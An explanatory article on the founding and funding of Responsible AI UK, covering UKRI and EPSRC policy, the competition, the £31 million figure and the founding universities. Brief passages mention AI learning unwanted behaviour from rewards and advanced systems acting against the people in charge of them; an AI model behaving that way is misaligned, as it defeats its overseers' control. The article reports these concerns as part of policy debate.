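# The founding of Responsible AI UK, the £31 million research programme announced in 2023

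## British public funding for AI research before the programme

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) is a national research programme on responsible AI, meaning AI designed, deployed and governed with attention to its effects on society as well as its technical performance. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public body that funds research, pays for the programme. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence, leads it from the University of Southampton. The Herald reported in June 2023 that the programme had been awarded £31 million from a £50 million package for trustworthy and secure AI.

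Little in Responsible AI UK's brief was new. Since early 2021, British funders had included trustworthy AI and a better-connected research community among the goals in their plans. They had also funded a programme with a similar structure, centred at the same university.

### UKRI, EPSRC and the Technology Missions Fund

UKRI consists of seven research councils together with Research England, which funds English universities, and Innovate UK, which supports business innovation. One of the seven councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), ran the competition that produced RAi UK. The council's remit includes mathematics, manufacturing, clean energy and digital technology.

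Research councils are separate from ministries, although the government funds them. Ministers set policy and, with the Treasury, decide how much to spend on a purpose. A council then invites applications and relies on researchers and other experts to read and rank them and to interview applicants. For example, when EPSRC (2022) described a scheme for new doctoral training centres in AI, the business department and the Treasury still had to approve the spending, but expert panels would assess the applications. Ministers can therefore increase spending on responsible AI without choosing who does the research, and a council may have a scheme ready before it can promise any money.

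RAi UK's money came from the UKRI Technology Missions Fund, which UKRI describes as a £320 million investment over the financial years 2022–23 to 2024–25. The fund covers four technologies that the government considers strategically important: AI, engineering biology, quantum technologies and future telecommunications. AI has the largest share, £110 million, which pays for new approaches to responsible and trustworthy AI, wider use of AI in high-growth industries, AI in healthcare, and AI that helps to cut greenhouse emissions.

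The government set up the fund to support the commercialisation and deployment of critical technologies. It funded responsible AI as part of this industrial policy, on the reasoning that businesses and the public will take up a technology more readily if they have grounds to trust it. This helps to explain why adoption and growth appear so often beside ethics in the funding documents.

### From the AI review to the plan of December 2022

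The policy history starts with a review of AI that UKRI carried out in 2019 and 2020. According to UKRI's *AI review*, its summary web page, the UK ranked third in the world for AI research and innovation but only eleventh for its ability to turn that work into practical innovation and impact. The full document, UKRI's *Transforming our world with AI* (2021), proposed many remedies, two of which are relevant to RAi UK.

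UKRI wanted new capabilities for responsible and trustworthy AI, which developers would design with an understanding of where it would be used and of public opinion. It also wanted a central organisation to convene a networked national research community, "building on the successes of The Alan Turing Institute", the national institute for data science and AI. UKRI treated these aims separately, with responsible AI as a kind of research to promote and networking as part of the environment that all AI research needed.

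The UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan that ministers presented to Parliament in September 2021, included both proposals. UKRI was to launch a National AI Research and Innovation Programme to turn a "rich but siloed and discipline-focused" landscape into a connected one. The programme's five aims included connecting researchers across the country and discovering new AI technologies, among them technical and "socio-technical" means of making AI responsible. ("Socio-technical" work studies a system together with the people and institutions around it.) The government chose the Turing Institute to coordinate the programme and serve as the hub of a national network.

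In May 2022 EPSRC and its American counterpart, the National Science Foundation, held a two-day online workshop for more than 40 AI researchers and leaders from the two countries. Wing and Wooldridge (2022), in *Findings and Recommendations of the May 2022 US-UK AI Workshop*, reported that the participants regarded trustworthy AI and explainable AI (systems that can give people an understandable reason for their output) as prominent problems that deserved more research. The two organisers had expected an almost entirely scientific discussion and were surprised that participants in every session raised the effects of AI on society almost at once.

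It is hard to judge how much the workshop shaped RAi UK, but it probably confirmed a direction that UKRI had already taken. In the equality assessment that accompanied the planned investment in November 2022, UKRI listed the workshop as only one of several consultations, alongside those with existing grant holders, EPSRC's advisory groups and the Turing Institute. UKRI also traced the investment there to the consultation for the AI review.

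Another council, the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), had already set up a programme with the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies the social effects of data and AI. UKRI's *Becoming the programme director for Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem* invited applications in 2022 for a director, who would have £3.5 million over three years and start by mid-November. AHRC kept a further budget for about twenty research fellowships and about five projects that would place ethics researchers inside technical teams. The director's duties included bringing together research communities, advising policymakers and filling gaps in knowledge and skills. RAi UK, the larger programme, later took on many of the same duties in a field that already had a convenor.

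EPSRC set out the whole plan at a public meeting on 2 December 2022. Its slides arranged the strategy under six headings: "Responsible Trustworthy AI", "Connectivity across the AI ecosystem", new AI capabilities, AI for particular challenges or "missions", innovation and adoption, and support for the environment in which AI research takes place. Funders use "ecosystem" to mean the researchers, firms, public bodies and civil society groups in a field and the links between them.

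Under the first heading, EPSRC listed new technical and socio-technical capabilities, the study of a technology's social effects during its development, and research to inform regulation and standards. Under connectivity, it listed bringing people together across British AI research and, again, the leadership of the Turing Institute. Another slide, the "investment model", added the individual investments to these headings, including one called "Trustworthy, Responsible AI" and, separately, the AHRC programme. The sums in the slides differ widely.

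| Investment in EPSRC's plan of December 2022 | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI centres for doctoral training in AI | up to £117 million | 10 to 15 centres, subject to government approval |
| EPSRC research hubs | about £80 million | Foundations of AI, AI for real data, AI for science and engineering |
| Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowships, third round | £20 million | Recruiting and keeping a small number of leading researchers |
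| Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem (AHRC and the Ada Lovelace Institute) | £8.5 million | AI ethics and regulation |
| Responsible and trustworthy AI | no figure | One investment, with terms to follow |

The £80 million for hubs is EPSRC's contribution only. British research councils usually pay 80% of a project's full economic cost, which includes overheads, and the universities cover the rest. The full economic cost of EPSRC's two calls for hubs was £100 million. The difference between the two measures often causes confusion in reports of British research funding.

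EPSRC did not explain why it gave no figure for responsible AI, but the order of its slides suggests that it had most likely designed the investment before it was free to announce the budget. After the named calls, the slides listed "additional hypothecated funding", meaning money that government reserves for a stated purpose. Elsewhere in the slides, EPSRC had marked such funds as subject to a business case. One slide near the end listed only three titles: responsible and trustworthy AI, AI for net zero, and AI for health. Together with Innovate UK's work on adoption, these match the four purposes of the AI money in the Technology Missions Fund.

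Under EPSRC's plan, every hub had to pay attention to responsible and trustworthy AI, and every hub director had to help convene the wider field. Responsible AI was also one of seven priority subjects for the doctoral centres. EPSRC asked many bodies to connect with one another but left open who would connect them all. Although the 2021 strategy gave that role to the Turing Institute, the University of Southampton describes RAi UK as a programme that will "coordinate the UK's AI research networks and programmes", with the Turing Institute among the bodies it works with.

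### What funders meant by "responsible" and "trustworthy"

Funders tended to pair the words "responsible" and "trustworthy" without distinguishing them. A few months after RAi UK's announcement, Innovate UK Business Connect's *Report on the Core Principles and Opportunities for Responsible and Trustworthy AI* (2023) clearly separated the two. It treats trustworthiness as a property of an AI system, which must be lawful, robust and ethical so that its users and the other people it affects have good reason to rely on it. Responsibility belongs to people, from chief executives to developers and end-users, who have duties to protect the interests and rights of others and must answer for their decisions. For a self-driving car, trustworthiness includes how reliably it brakes, while responsibility concerns whether the maker or the driver answers for a crash.

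The report drew six principles from more than 40 academic and policy documents:

- appropriate transparency and explainability, which the other five presuppose
- safety, security and robustness
- non-maleficence, or doing no harm
- privacy
- fairness and justice
- accountability

Innovate UK Business Connect treated safety and non-maleficence as separate principles because safety concerns harm from a malfunction, while a system that works perfectly can still do harm if someone uses it for a bad purpose. Its list of principles is broad enough to include the energy that large language models consume and fair pay for the people who label training data. A programme on responsible AI could therefore fund research in law, sociology and software engineering.

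Research on the safety of the most advanced models addresses the narrower question of whether very capable systems could give people the means to cause mass harm, or could act against the intentions of the people in charge of them. The National AI Strategy treated this separately from responsible AI. It assigned catastrophic risk to work with national security officials, defence and leading researchers, and responsible AI to UKRI's research programme. The UK Government put its "first focus" on the economic and social outcomes of existing systems, though it also undertook to take seriously the possibility of artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's.

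The distinction is less clear in the research itself. Wing and Wooldridge recorded three senses of trustworthiness among the workshop's participants. In one, a system is trustworthy if someone can prove mathematically that it behaves as its designer intended. Engineers do this for critical hardware and software, but the methods do not scale to neural networks. Another concerns brittleness, since a network can completely misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to notice.

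The third sense is whether a system learns human preferences and values properly, which researchers on advanced AI call alignment. A program that learns by pursuing a reward may pick up behaviour that nobody wanted, and the choice of whose values it should learn is partly political. The funders' idea of trustworthy AI could include alignment as one concern among many, but their documents give far more space to bias, transparency and accountability in systems already in use.

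### The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme

RAi UK's direct forerunner was the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme. Autonomous systems are technologies that take in information, learn and make decisions with little or no human control, from driverless cars and drones to software. In June 2020, the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* announced that UKRI would spend £33 million on the subject, including £12 million for a central hub. Southampton would run the hub with King's College London and the University of Nottingham, under Ramchurn's leadership. More than 60 partners had joined, including BAE Systems, the BBC, IBM and Microsoft Research. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* says the hub began work in September 2020 and describes the hub as the programme's "shop window".

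The hub had six associated research projects, which UKRI called nodes, each led by a different university. They covered functionality (Bristol), governance and regulation (Edinburgh), resilience (York), trust (Heriot-Watt), verifiability (Leicester) and security (Lancaster). All six concerned how to make a machine dependable once it leaves controlled conditions. UKRI (2021) explained that a system that meets many people and changing circumstances may produce unforeseen results. Careful design and testing would therefore not be enough without proper oversight and attention to law, ethics and social setting.

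University of Southampton's *Southampton to lead £12 million platform for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) described seven nodes in the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, but UKRI funded six. In February 2021 UKRI opened a separate £3 million competition for up to four smaller projects on responsibility. This competition may have replaced the seventh node, since National Technology News' *Universities get £3m to bring trust to autonomous systems* gives £3 million as the size of the Heriot-Watt node. The £12 million hub, six nodes of that size and the responsibility competition would total about £33 million, close to UKRI's later figure of £33.7 million.

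"Responsibility" had a narrower meaning in that competition than "responsible AI" later acquired. UKRI wanted methods for designing autonomous systems that operate ethically and legally, and for tracing who is accountable for their decisions and failures. It told applicants not to propose general work on responsible research and innovation, the practice by which researchers consider the social consequences of their own projects. RAi UK's bid, however, made that practice one of its founding principles.

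The TAS programme and RAi UK are much more alike in organisation. UKRI gave the TAS programme three objectives: to build a connected community across disciplines, to do leading fundamental research, and to provide a single point of contact for outsiders who needed expertise. These are close to RAi UK's brief, with "AI" in place of "autonomous systems". The main difference is that RAi UK had to coordinate with organisations outside its own programme. The TAS hub worked with nodes inside its programme, and UKRI made collaboration with the hub a condition of the responsibility grants. RAi UK's intended partners, according to the University of Southampton, included the Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the new research hubs and the doctoral centres, all of which had their own leaders and budgets.

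The two programmes also overlapped in time. The responsibility projects began on 1 January 2022 and were due to run for 30 months, until mid-2024. The TAS programme was therefore still running when EPSRC invited bids for the investment that became RAi UK.

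## The competition and the winning bid, 2022 to 2023

EPSRC opened the competition around the end of November 2022. AHRC, the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) and Innovate UK, which are also parts of UKRI, joined it as funders. The University of Cambridge's *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2022), an entry in the university's list of funding opportunities, is dated 1 December and gives a total budget of £31.2 million. EPSRC's slides at the public meeting the next day still did not include the figure.

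UKRI could fund the winner only if the business department and the Treasury approved the business case, according to *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, its official notice of the call.

### One award for a leadership team

UKRI would make a single award of up to £25 million to a "leadership team" of academics and practitioners from several disciplines and more than one university. The team would mainly work out what research the country needed and then commission it, whereas applicants for an ordinary research grant describe the research they intend to do.

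UKRI suggested dividing the money into three roughly equal shares, each about £8.3 million of a £25 million award. The first would pay for the team and its own research. The second would be a flexible fund for research led by the consortium, and the third a flexible fund for everyone else, which the team would distribute through small competitions. About two thirds of the award would therefore go to projects that did not yet exist when the panel chose the winner.

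The argument for this design was that AHRC, ESRC and EPSRC had each funded relevant research, but "in a piecemeal approach". UKRI was offering £25 million for one team to connect that work and fill four gaps. It thought Britain lacked AI technologies that reflect values such as fairness, that protect privacy and limit unjust bias, that the people they affect can understand, and that are reliable and secure. One of the team's early tasks was to define "responsible and trustworthy" and find out how the meaning varied between fields.

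The terms favoured people who already held UKRI funding. UKRI told applicants that a bid would not be competitive unless it represented a large cross section of the AI research UKRI already funded, and every leadership team had to include members from those investments. These terms make sense if the purpose was to connect existing investments, but a newcomer had about twelve weeks, including Christmas, to assemble such a group. Ramchurn already had a network of partners through the TAS hub.

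UKRI kept the two most obvious national institutes, the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, out of the contest. Neither would write letters of support for any bidder, although the winner would have to work closely with both. The new programme would also be governed separately from them. For responsible AI at least, UKRI was giving the new programme much of the connecting work that the 2021 strategy had assigned to the Turing Institute.

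### From a short survey to an interview

The Cambridge entry gives 11 January 2023 as the closing date, but UKRI's deadline for full bids was 4 p.m. on 23 February. The January date was probably the deadline for an earlier online survey, though UKRI's notice gives no date for it. UKRI asked prospective bidders to complete the survey with a title, the names of the investigators and a description of about 200 words. They could change any of this later, so UKRI could not use the survey to reject bids. Full bids included an eight-page case for support.

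UKRI did not use postal peer review, in which outside specialists send written opinions on a proposal. Council staff would remove any bid outside the call's remit, and an interdisciplinary panel would then choose applicants to interview two weeks later. The lead applicant could bring up to four colleagues to the interview. Halfway through, the applicants would have a break to reconsider their answers while the panel discussed what else to ask.

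The primary criteria were "fit" to the call and the quality of the research. The applicants' track record had a lower formal weight, but UKRI said the interview questions would concentrate on the leadership team and on quality, so the people may have mattered more in practice than the criteria imply.

The process had to be fast because only 67 days separated the February deadline from the start date of 1 May, which UKRI refused to move. A panel without written reviews may miss a technical weakness that a specialist would notice. That risk was smaller than usual here, because the bids contained relatively little finished research design and an interview is a reasonable way to judge a team. UKRI acknowledged in its equality assessment that applicants cannot be anonymous in an interview and that unconscious bias becomes more likely. Its remedies included briefings for panel members and a target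 of at least 30% for the under-represented gender on the panel.

UKRI expected "a high level of interest" but wanted only a few strong bids, so it allowed each person to join no more than two and to lead only one. The number of teams that competed is unknown, as UKRI did not give it when announcing the winner in June 2023. Southampton's success is therefore weak evidence of how strong its bid was compared with the alternatives.

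### What the £31 million measures

The widely reported £31 million for RAi UK may not be the amount UKRI agreed to pay. UKRI would contribute at most £25 million, at 80% of full economic cost, which implies a full cost of up to £31.25 million. fundsforNGOs, a website that republishes funding calls, listed that sum as the total fund, and Cambridge's £31.2 million looks like the same figure with its last digit dropped.

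| Case | UKRI pays (80%) | Universities bear (20%) | Full economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The award at its advertised maximum | £25 million | £6.25 million | £31.25 million |
| With a possible extra £5 million | £30 million | £7.5 million | £37.5 million |
| If UKRI pays the whole headline sum | £31 million | £7.75 million | £38.75 million |

The extra £5 million was an option in the call. The winner would write a plan during its first six months and, if UKRI approved it, could spend the money in the second year.

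The official wording suggests otherwise. UKRI said that "£31 million has been awarded" to the consortium, and the government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research* described the £31 million as part of an investment that UKRI would deliver. Most readers would take both statements to mean £31 million of public money. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in the University of Southampton's research magazine Re:action, listed the award as "£31m over 60 months" without saying which measure it used. The magazine gave most of the other awards to the nearest pound, so this entry may repeat the headline figure.

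The £31 million is probably the programme's full economic cost. If it were UKRI's own contribution, UKRI would have exceeded its published maximum by £6 million before the programme had submitted the plan that was supposed to release £5 million. Neither UKRI nor the university explained the figure. The natural place to check is the grant's entry in Gateway to Research, UKRI's public database of awards.

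The ambiguity also affects later figures. RAi UK's first annual report, *Vision to Reality* (2024), describes a "£35 million UKRI investment", apparently the original £31 million plus £4 million that UKRI added later. If the £31 million is a full cost, UKRI's share of the £35 million would be about £29 million at most.

UKRI planned to spend £4 million in 2023–24, £6 million in 2024–25 and £5 million in each of the three years after that. The programme could not move money between the first two years. For the last three, UKRI intended the money mainly for research within EPSRC's remit "due to the source of the funding", although it might widen the remit if later budgets allowed. The Technology Missions Fund ends in March 2025, when the spending rules change. The fund was probably meant to pay for the first two years and EPSRC for the rest, especially as UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects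 to address rapid AI advances* names both as backers of the programme.

UKRI had guaranteed the full range of disciplines for only two of the five years, which was awkward for a programme that was supposed to unite engineers with lawyers, social scientists and artists.

### The "AI UK" proposal

The winning bid was titled "AI UK: Creating an International Ecosystem for Responsible AI Research and Innovation". By summer 2023, Re:action was listing the award as Responsible AI UK. In its project summary, the University of Southampton promised a "human-centred approach" and a toolkit of technologies, case studies, guidelines, policies and frameworks "for all key sectors of the economy". Leaders from all four UK nations would run the programme.

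The bidders adopted three principles, all of which UKRI required: equality, diversity and inclusion; responsible research and innovation; and "Trusted Research", the British term for protecting sensitive work and intellectual property in international collaborations. Every bid had to budget for at least one post responsible for equality and diversity, and EPSRC could suspend the grant if the holder neglected trusted research.

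The proposal divided the work into four strands. Under the first, "Ecosystem Creation and Management", the team would choose the programme's themes, form partnerships with universities, businesses and government, and decide how to measure the programme's impact. It would also identify "course corrections to national policy", for example in industrial strategy. Because the government was funding the programme, the team would be recommending policy changes to its own funder.

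In the research and innovation strand, large consortia would study fundamental problems, "integrative" projects would link existing teams, and early-stage or industry-led projects would bring in new people. On its website, RAi UK describes the consortium research as a mixture of science and engineering, socio-technical work and "creative practice". According to RAi UK's *Guiding Principles*, most of the programme's budget and time goes to funding, which is consistent with how UKRI had suggested dividing the money.

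The skills strand was to turn research into training and "skills frameworks", which set out what people in a given role need to know. The bidders meant it to serve the developers, users and customers of AI. A hospital manager who buys a diagnostic system, for example, needs to know what evidence to demand from the seller, even if the manager will never build or operate one. The team also offered to contribute to an online academy connected with the national AI strategy.

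Finally, under public and policy engagement, the team would advise policymakers and regulators, respond to new concerns and the need for standards, and help build "capacity for public accountability". Regulators were already asking questions in 2023, but the new research would take years to produce answers, so the team would at first have to rely on what other researchers had already found.

All four strands correspond closely to what UKRI asked for in its instructions: research and training programmes, white papers, public engagement and a diverse network. By its first annual report, RAi UK had five "pillars", because it had given equality and diversity their own, called "Equities". It had also renamed ecosystem "creation" as ecosystem "coordination", a more modest and probably more accurate word.

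### An ecosystem made from existing parts

RAi UK explained what it meant by an ecosystem at its first town hall meeting, attended by about a hundred people at Goodenough College in London on 26 June 2023. In its account of the meeting, it defined the term as a community in a particular environment, "with all its relationships and exchanges". It called the responsible AI ecosystem "fragmented" and described its own task as "gluing the existing parts together". It planned to connect institutions and publicise existing work, as well as start new projects.

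Ramchurn (2024) drew this landscape as a diagram in *Connecting UK Research to Responsible AI*, a set of slides for an industry event. Besides RAi UK, the diagram contained fourteen organisations or groups of organisations, including government, industry, the Turing Institute, the national academies, the new AI hubs, the British standards body and the TAS hub.

Several of the programme's leaders already belonged to the bodies they meant to connect. Gina Neff, listed by RAi UK as a deputy chief executive, was also associate director of ESRC's Digital Good Network. Caitlin Bentley co-directed a UKRI doctoral centre in safe and trusted AI, Jack Stilgoe was a fellow of the Turing Institute, and Sana Khareghani had headed the government's Office for AI. Such people can make introductions quickly, but it is less clear that they would reach groups UKRI was not already funding.

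The claim that the field was fragmented was plausible, and ministers and UKRI had both made it before. But none of them offered a measure of the fragmentation, such as the number of projects that duplicated one another or the share of researchers who had never worked outside their own discipline. It is also not obvious that a crowded field needs another organisation, since the AHRC programme and the Turing Institute already had roles in bringing people together.

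The first of RAi UK's guiding principles is "Convening, not competing". Unlike a mere network, the programme could offer grants, which give people a reason to take part and work together. But they also complicate the relationship, since the organisation that brings people together then decides which of them to fund. In its *Guiding Principles*, RAi UK admits that funding "creates winners and losers" and promises fair assessment, feedback and explanations on request. UKRI had foreseen the problem too, and required formal rules for decisions about the flexible funds and an independent advisory board that would meet at least every six months and include a UKRI representative.

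The founders also wanted to direct attention to AI already in use. At the town hall, Wendy Hall, a Southampton computer scientist on the leadership team, complained that "AI Safety" had suddenly become the buzzword and asked for "some sanity". Hall acknowledged in an article for Re:action at about the same time that the risks of AI could, in the extreme, include a threat to humanity's existence, but the founders preferred to start with what people could do about present systems.

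### How far the mission could be measured

Ramchurn told the town hall that RAi UK's mission was to develop national and international conversations about AI, provide spaces where everyone in its community could be heard "regardless of seniority or loudness", and deliver research on challenges such as climate change and national security.

In its annual report, RAi UK (2025) listed 157 publications, 103 collaborations and partnerships, 432 engagement activities and 36 cases of influence on policy. The figures come from Researchfish, an online system in which grant holders report their own results. The programme also said it had engaged 108 universities, 236 companies, 35 government agencies and 37 non-governmental organisations.

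Counts like these show that the programme was busy and had a wide reach, but they are much weaker evidence about fragmentation. A university may count as "engaged" after sending one person to a workshop, and 108 universities could each have a link to RAi UK and none to one another. A better test would compare who worked with whom in 2023 and some years later, and estimate how many of those partnerships would continue without the grant. Joint publications and grant records make this possible in principle. UKRI had suggested that bidders map the field and its gaps, and such a map could have been the starting point.

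UKRI expected businesses, charities and public bodies to contribute cash or help in kind, and made these contributions one of the programme's performance indicators. RAi UK's report gives a figure from Researchfish of £1.9 million in "future funding" and elsewhere estimates at least £3 million in "follow on funding". These figures depend on how funding is defined, and neither is necessarily the same as what partners contributed.

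The wider outcomes in UKRI's call are much harder to test. By the end of the award, the public was supposed to understand, trust and accept AI more, and businesses to adopt more of it. Surveys can track these changes, but they cannot easily separate the effect of one research programme from the effects of new products, news coverage and government policy. RAi UK could test the part of its mission about hearing quieter voices by asking its own members whether they felt heard, but not by counting the roundtables it held.

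Treating acceptance as a goal is also flawed. Good research on responsible AI will sometimes find that a system is unfair or unreliable and that nobody should use it. Trust and adoption would then rightly fall, but the programme would appear to have done worse by UKRI's measures. A better measure would be whether people trust the systems that deserve it and refuse those that do not, but UKRI did not include this among its desired outcomes.

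UKRI had ways to check on progress. It required annual reports, could withhold payments if the performance data were late or poor, and scheduled a review in the second year to settle the plan for the last three years. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reports in *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) that UKRI systematically commissions evaluations of programmes worth more than £20 million. RAi UK is above that threshold whether its award was £25 million or £31 million.

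## The June 2023 announcement and the universities behind it

Chloe Smith, the technology secretary, announced the winner of the competition on 14 June 2023 in a keynote speech at London Tech Week, an annual industry event. RAi UK dates its beginning to 1 May, six weeks earlier.

### The £54 million package

RAi UK's £31 million was the largest part of a £54 million package. According to UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*, the rest was £13 million for 13 projects on reaching net zero, £8 million for two fellowships at the University of Oxford, and £2 million for 42 feasibility studies in businesses. The businesses would look at tools for assessing AI systems on criteria such as fairness or privacy. Successful businesses could then share a further £19 million outside the £54 million total.

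Other reports that month gave different totals. The Herald and University of Glasgow's *UofG lends support to £31m Responsible AI consortium* (2023) gave £50 million, and Times Higher Education's *Southampton to lead £31 million ethical AI research project* (2023) gave "more than £50 million". University of Nottingham's *Nottingham researchers receive share of £31 million* (2023) and University of Southampton's *UK to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023) gave £52 million. The parts come to exactly £52 million without the business studies, so Nottingham and Southampton probably counted only the university awards. The £50 million is most likely rounded, since Glasgow listed the same parts as UKRI. Smith also announced a separate £50 million to try out new ways of organising research in any field, which is easy to mistake for the AI package.

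Explaining the funding in the government's press release, *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*, Smith talked about Britain's trillion-dollar tech sector and the need to "harness its opportunities". In the statement UKRI published, she instead called the "safe and responsible development of AI" one of the government's top priorities.

The University of Southampton also described the award inconsistently. Its *UK plans to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023) promised an international research and innovation "institute", while its Web Science Institute used the word "ecosystem" in an otherwise similar notice on the same day. In August, the university's *Southampton at heart of UK's plans to become AI powerhouse* (2023) described experts from across the world coming to work in the city. "Ecosystem" was the better description because the award was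 meant mostly for research projects, many of them at other universities.

### Why Southampton

Southampton got its place in the programme because it was part of the bid UKRI chose. UKRI gave no reasons in its announcement for preferring this team to its rivals, so any explanation beyond the published criteria is partly inference.

In its criteria, UKRI asked for a group that would "lead the UK agenda" and unite technical researchers with those in the social sciences and humanities. It also expected the leaders to give the programme more time than a standard research grant requires.

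The participants gave their own reasons. Ramchurn told the university's press office that Southampton had a long history of AI research, and the university pointed to recent work such as underwater robots meant to stop illegal fishing. Several other British universities could have made a similar claim. Tom Rodden, a computer scientist at the University of Nottingham, gave his university a more specific reason, which was that the consortium built on a long collaboration between Southampton and Nottingham. The two universities had studied new technologies with the people who use them, which is close to what UKRI was asking for.

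Ramchurn's field also fitted the call. He works on AI in settings where people and machines have to cooperate, including energy systems and disaster response. On launch day his university called him the principal investigator, the person who leads a grant and answers to the funder for it, while the University of Glasgow called him chief executive. RAi UK later adopted the second title in its annual reports, and it suits a job that is largely about running a funding programme.

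Wendy Hall was the best-known member of the Southampton team. She is Regius Professor of Computer Science, a chair created by the Crown, and directs the Web Science Institute. The project's entry in the university's research listings, *AI UK*, names her as a researcher on the award. She later chaired the programme's Ambassadors Council, a group meant to connect it with influential organisations abroad. At the launch of the five-year, £31 million programme, she said that Britain could become "the dominant force" in responsible AI and its regulation.

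Continuity with the TAS hub probably best explains Southampton's success, although this is an inference. The three universities that ran the hub, Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London, all joined the new consortium. In its first annual report, RAi UK listed a leadership team of sixteen, eleven of them from these three universities. All fifteen researchers it profiled also worked at the three universities. Besides Ramchurn, the hub's research director (Joel Fischer of Nottingham) and its director of advocacy and engagement (Kate Devlin of King's) took senior posts in RAi UK. Angela Westley, who had managed the hub's operations, became RAi UK's head of operations.

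A panel could reasonably have seen this overlap as an advantage, because the team had already worked together, run funding competitions and reported to UKRI, so it could start quickly. But some overlap was inevitable whoever won, because UKRI had told applicants to include people it already funded. Ramchurn was also still listed as director of the TAS hub in RAi UK's first year, which seems at odds with UKRI's demand for an unusual amount of the leaders' time.

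By August the university was reporting support from the Prime Minister's office, Google and the Metropolitan Police, but it did not explain what the support was. Such backing is useful to a programme that wants to change how organisations use AI. It also carries a risk, because the programme might have to criticise how Google or the police use AI.

### The eight founding universities

RAi UK usually lists eight universities as its founders, five in England and one each in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The table shows the leading figure at each university. Where the June 2023 announcements did not include a name, the table uses the one in the first annual report.

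| University | Nation | Leading figure | Field | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southampton | England | Gopal Ramchurn | AI | Principal investigator and chief executive |
| Nottingham | England | Tom Rodden | Interactive computing | Co-chair of the leadership team |
| King's College London | England | Kate Devlin | AI and society | Head of the King's part of the programme |
| Cambridge | England | Gina Neff | Social effects of technology | Director of the strategy group |
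| University College London (UCL) | England | Jack Stilgoe | Science and technology policy | In the first annual report, deputy chair for ecosystem coordination |
| Glasgow | Scotland | Muffy Calder | Formal methods | Co-chair of the leadership team |
| Swansea | Wales | Matt Jones | Human-computer interaction | Member of the leadership team |
| Queen's University Belfast | Northern Ireland | Máire O'Neill | Hardware security | In the first annual report, member of the team |

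It is unclear whether UCL was part of the consortium at the launch. Swansea University (2023) listed Edinburgh as a member that June but not UCL. A minister named UCL as a partner in October, and by 30 November Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *How are Responsible AI UK connecting the AI ecosystem* (2023) listed the eight universities in the table. Either Swansea made a mistake or the membership changed after the announcement.

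The universities' announcements in June named ten leaders. Six are in the table with a launch role. The other four were Hall at Southampton and three of Devlin's colleagues at King's: Caitlin Bentley, who was to run the skills programme; Sana Khareghani; and Prokar Dasgupta, a surgeon who was to lead on healthcare. The annual report lists a team of sixteen, which includes these ten plus O'Neill, Stilgoe, Fischer and three others. The additional six may have been there from the start, as press offices tend to mention only their own most prominent people. Bashar Nuseibeh of the Open University, whom Responsible AI UK now lists as chair of research, was not among the sixteen, so he appears to have joined later.

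The programme had leaders from all four nations, but thirteen of the sixteen worked at English universities, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had one each. RAi UK tried to make up for this by holding town halls in Belfast, Glasgow and Cardiff in its first autumn. The government took less care to represent all four nations. When Viscount Camrose, then a minister in the science department, was asked in October 2023 what had become of the £31 million, he said that the partners "include" Southampton, UCL, King's and Cambridge, which are all English. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces his answer.

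How the founders divided the money is mostly unknown. King's College London's *King's awarded £5m UKRI funding for AI research* (2023) gives the one known share, and £5 million would be a surprisingly large part of the £31 million, about 16%. Under the split UKRI had suggested, the whole leadership team would have had about £8.3 million for its own costs and research, and King's could hardly have received £5 million of that. The £5 million therefore probably includes money for King's to pass on to others, perhaps through the skills programme, whose manager worked at King's and supported the programme's funding calls.

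King's placed its part of the programme in the Faculty of Arts and Humanities, which Devlin called "particularly exciting". This was unusual for an award from the engineering council, and good evidence that the founders took the call's demand for several disciplines seriously. But none of the sixteen was listed as a specialist in the alignment or control of advanced AI.

### The Taskforce and the safety summit

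In her statement for UKRI, Smith said RAi UK would complement the government's other work on AI, including the Foundation Model Taskforce and a global summit on AI safety. The government had announced the Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in funding, about three times RAi UK's budget, to work on the most capable general-purpose models. The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November. The Taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before companies release them. CEPA, a policy institute, reports that recruiting from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories helped AISI win the companies' trust.

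RAi UK was a founding partner of the AI Fringe, a series of public events held around the time of the summit, where its members discussed national security, the future of work and the risks of AI for marginalised communities. After the summit, the programme supported its own approach by quoting the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments had called for AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". Five months before the summit, Hall had complained that "AI Safety" was a buzzword.

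The two efforts later moved further apart. When the government renamed AISI in February 2025, it stressed that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as Fortune (2025) reported. Bias is central to responsible AI research, so the government's best-known body for testing AI would not examine much of what RAi UK focused on, which made programmes such as RAi UK more important for work on bias.

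### The founders on existential risk

"We don't need to fear artificial intelligence, it won't threaten humanity," Ramchurn said in the University of Southampton's launch statement. He thought AI was important because it could change how society operates, and he wanted researchers to understand its effects on people's wellbeing and rights. In August he said that the public did not yet trust AI, perhaps because it used personal data in ways people would not want.

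Many people in the field disagreed. Two weeks before the launch, hundreds of researchers and company leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. People who hold this view argue that a company may build a system more capable than people before anyone knows how to control it, that the mistake could be impossible to undo, and that even a small chance of this justifies a great deal of work in advance.

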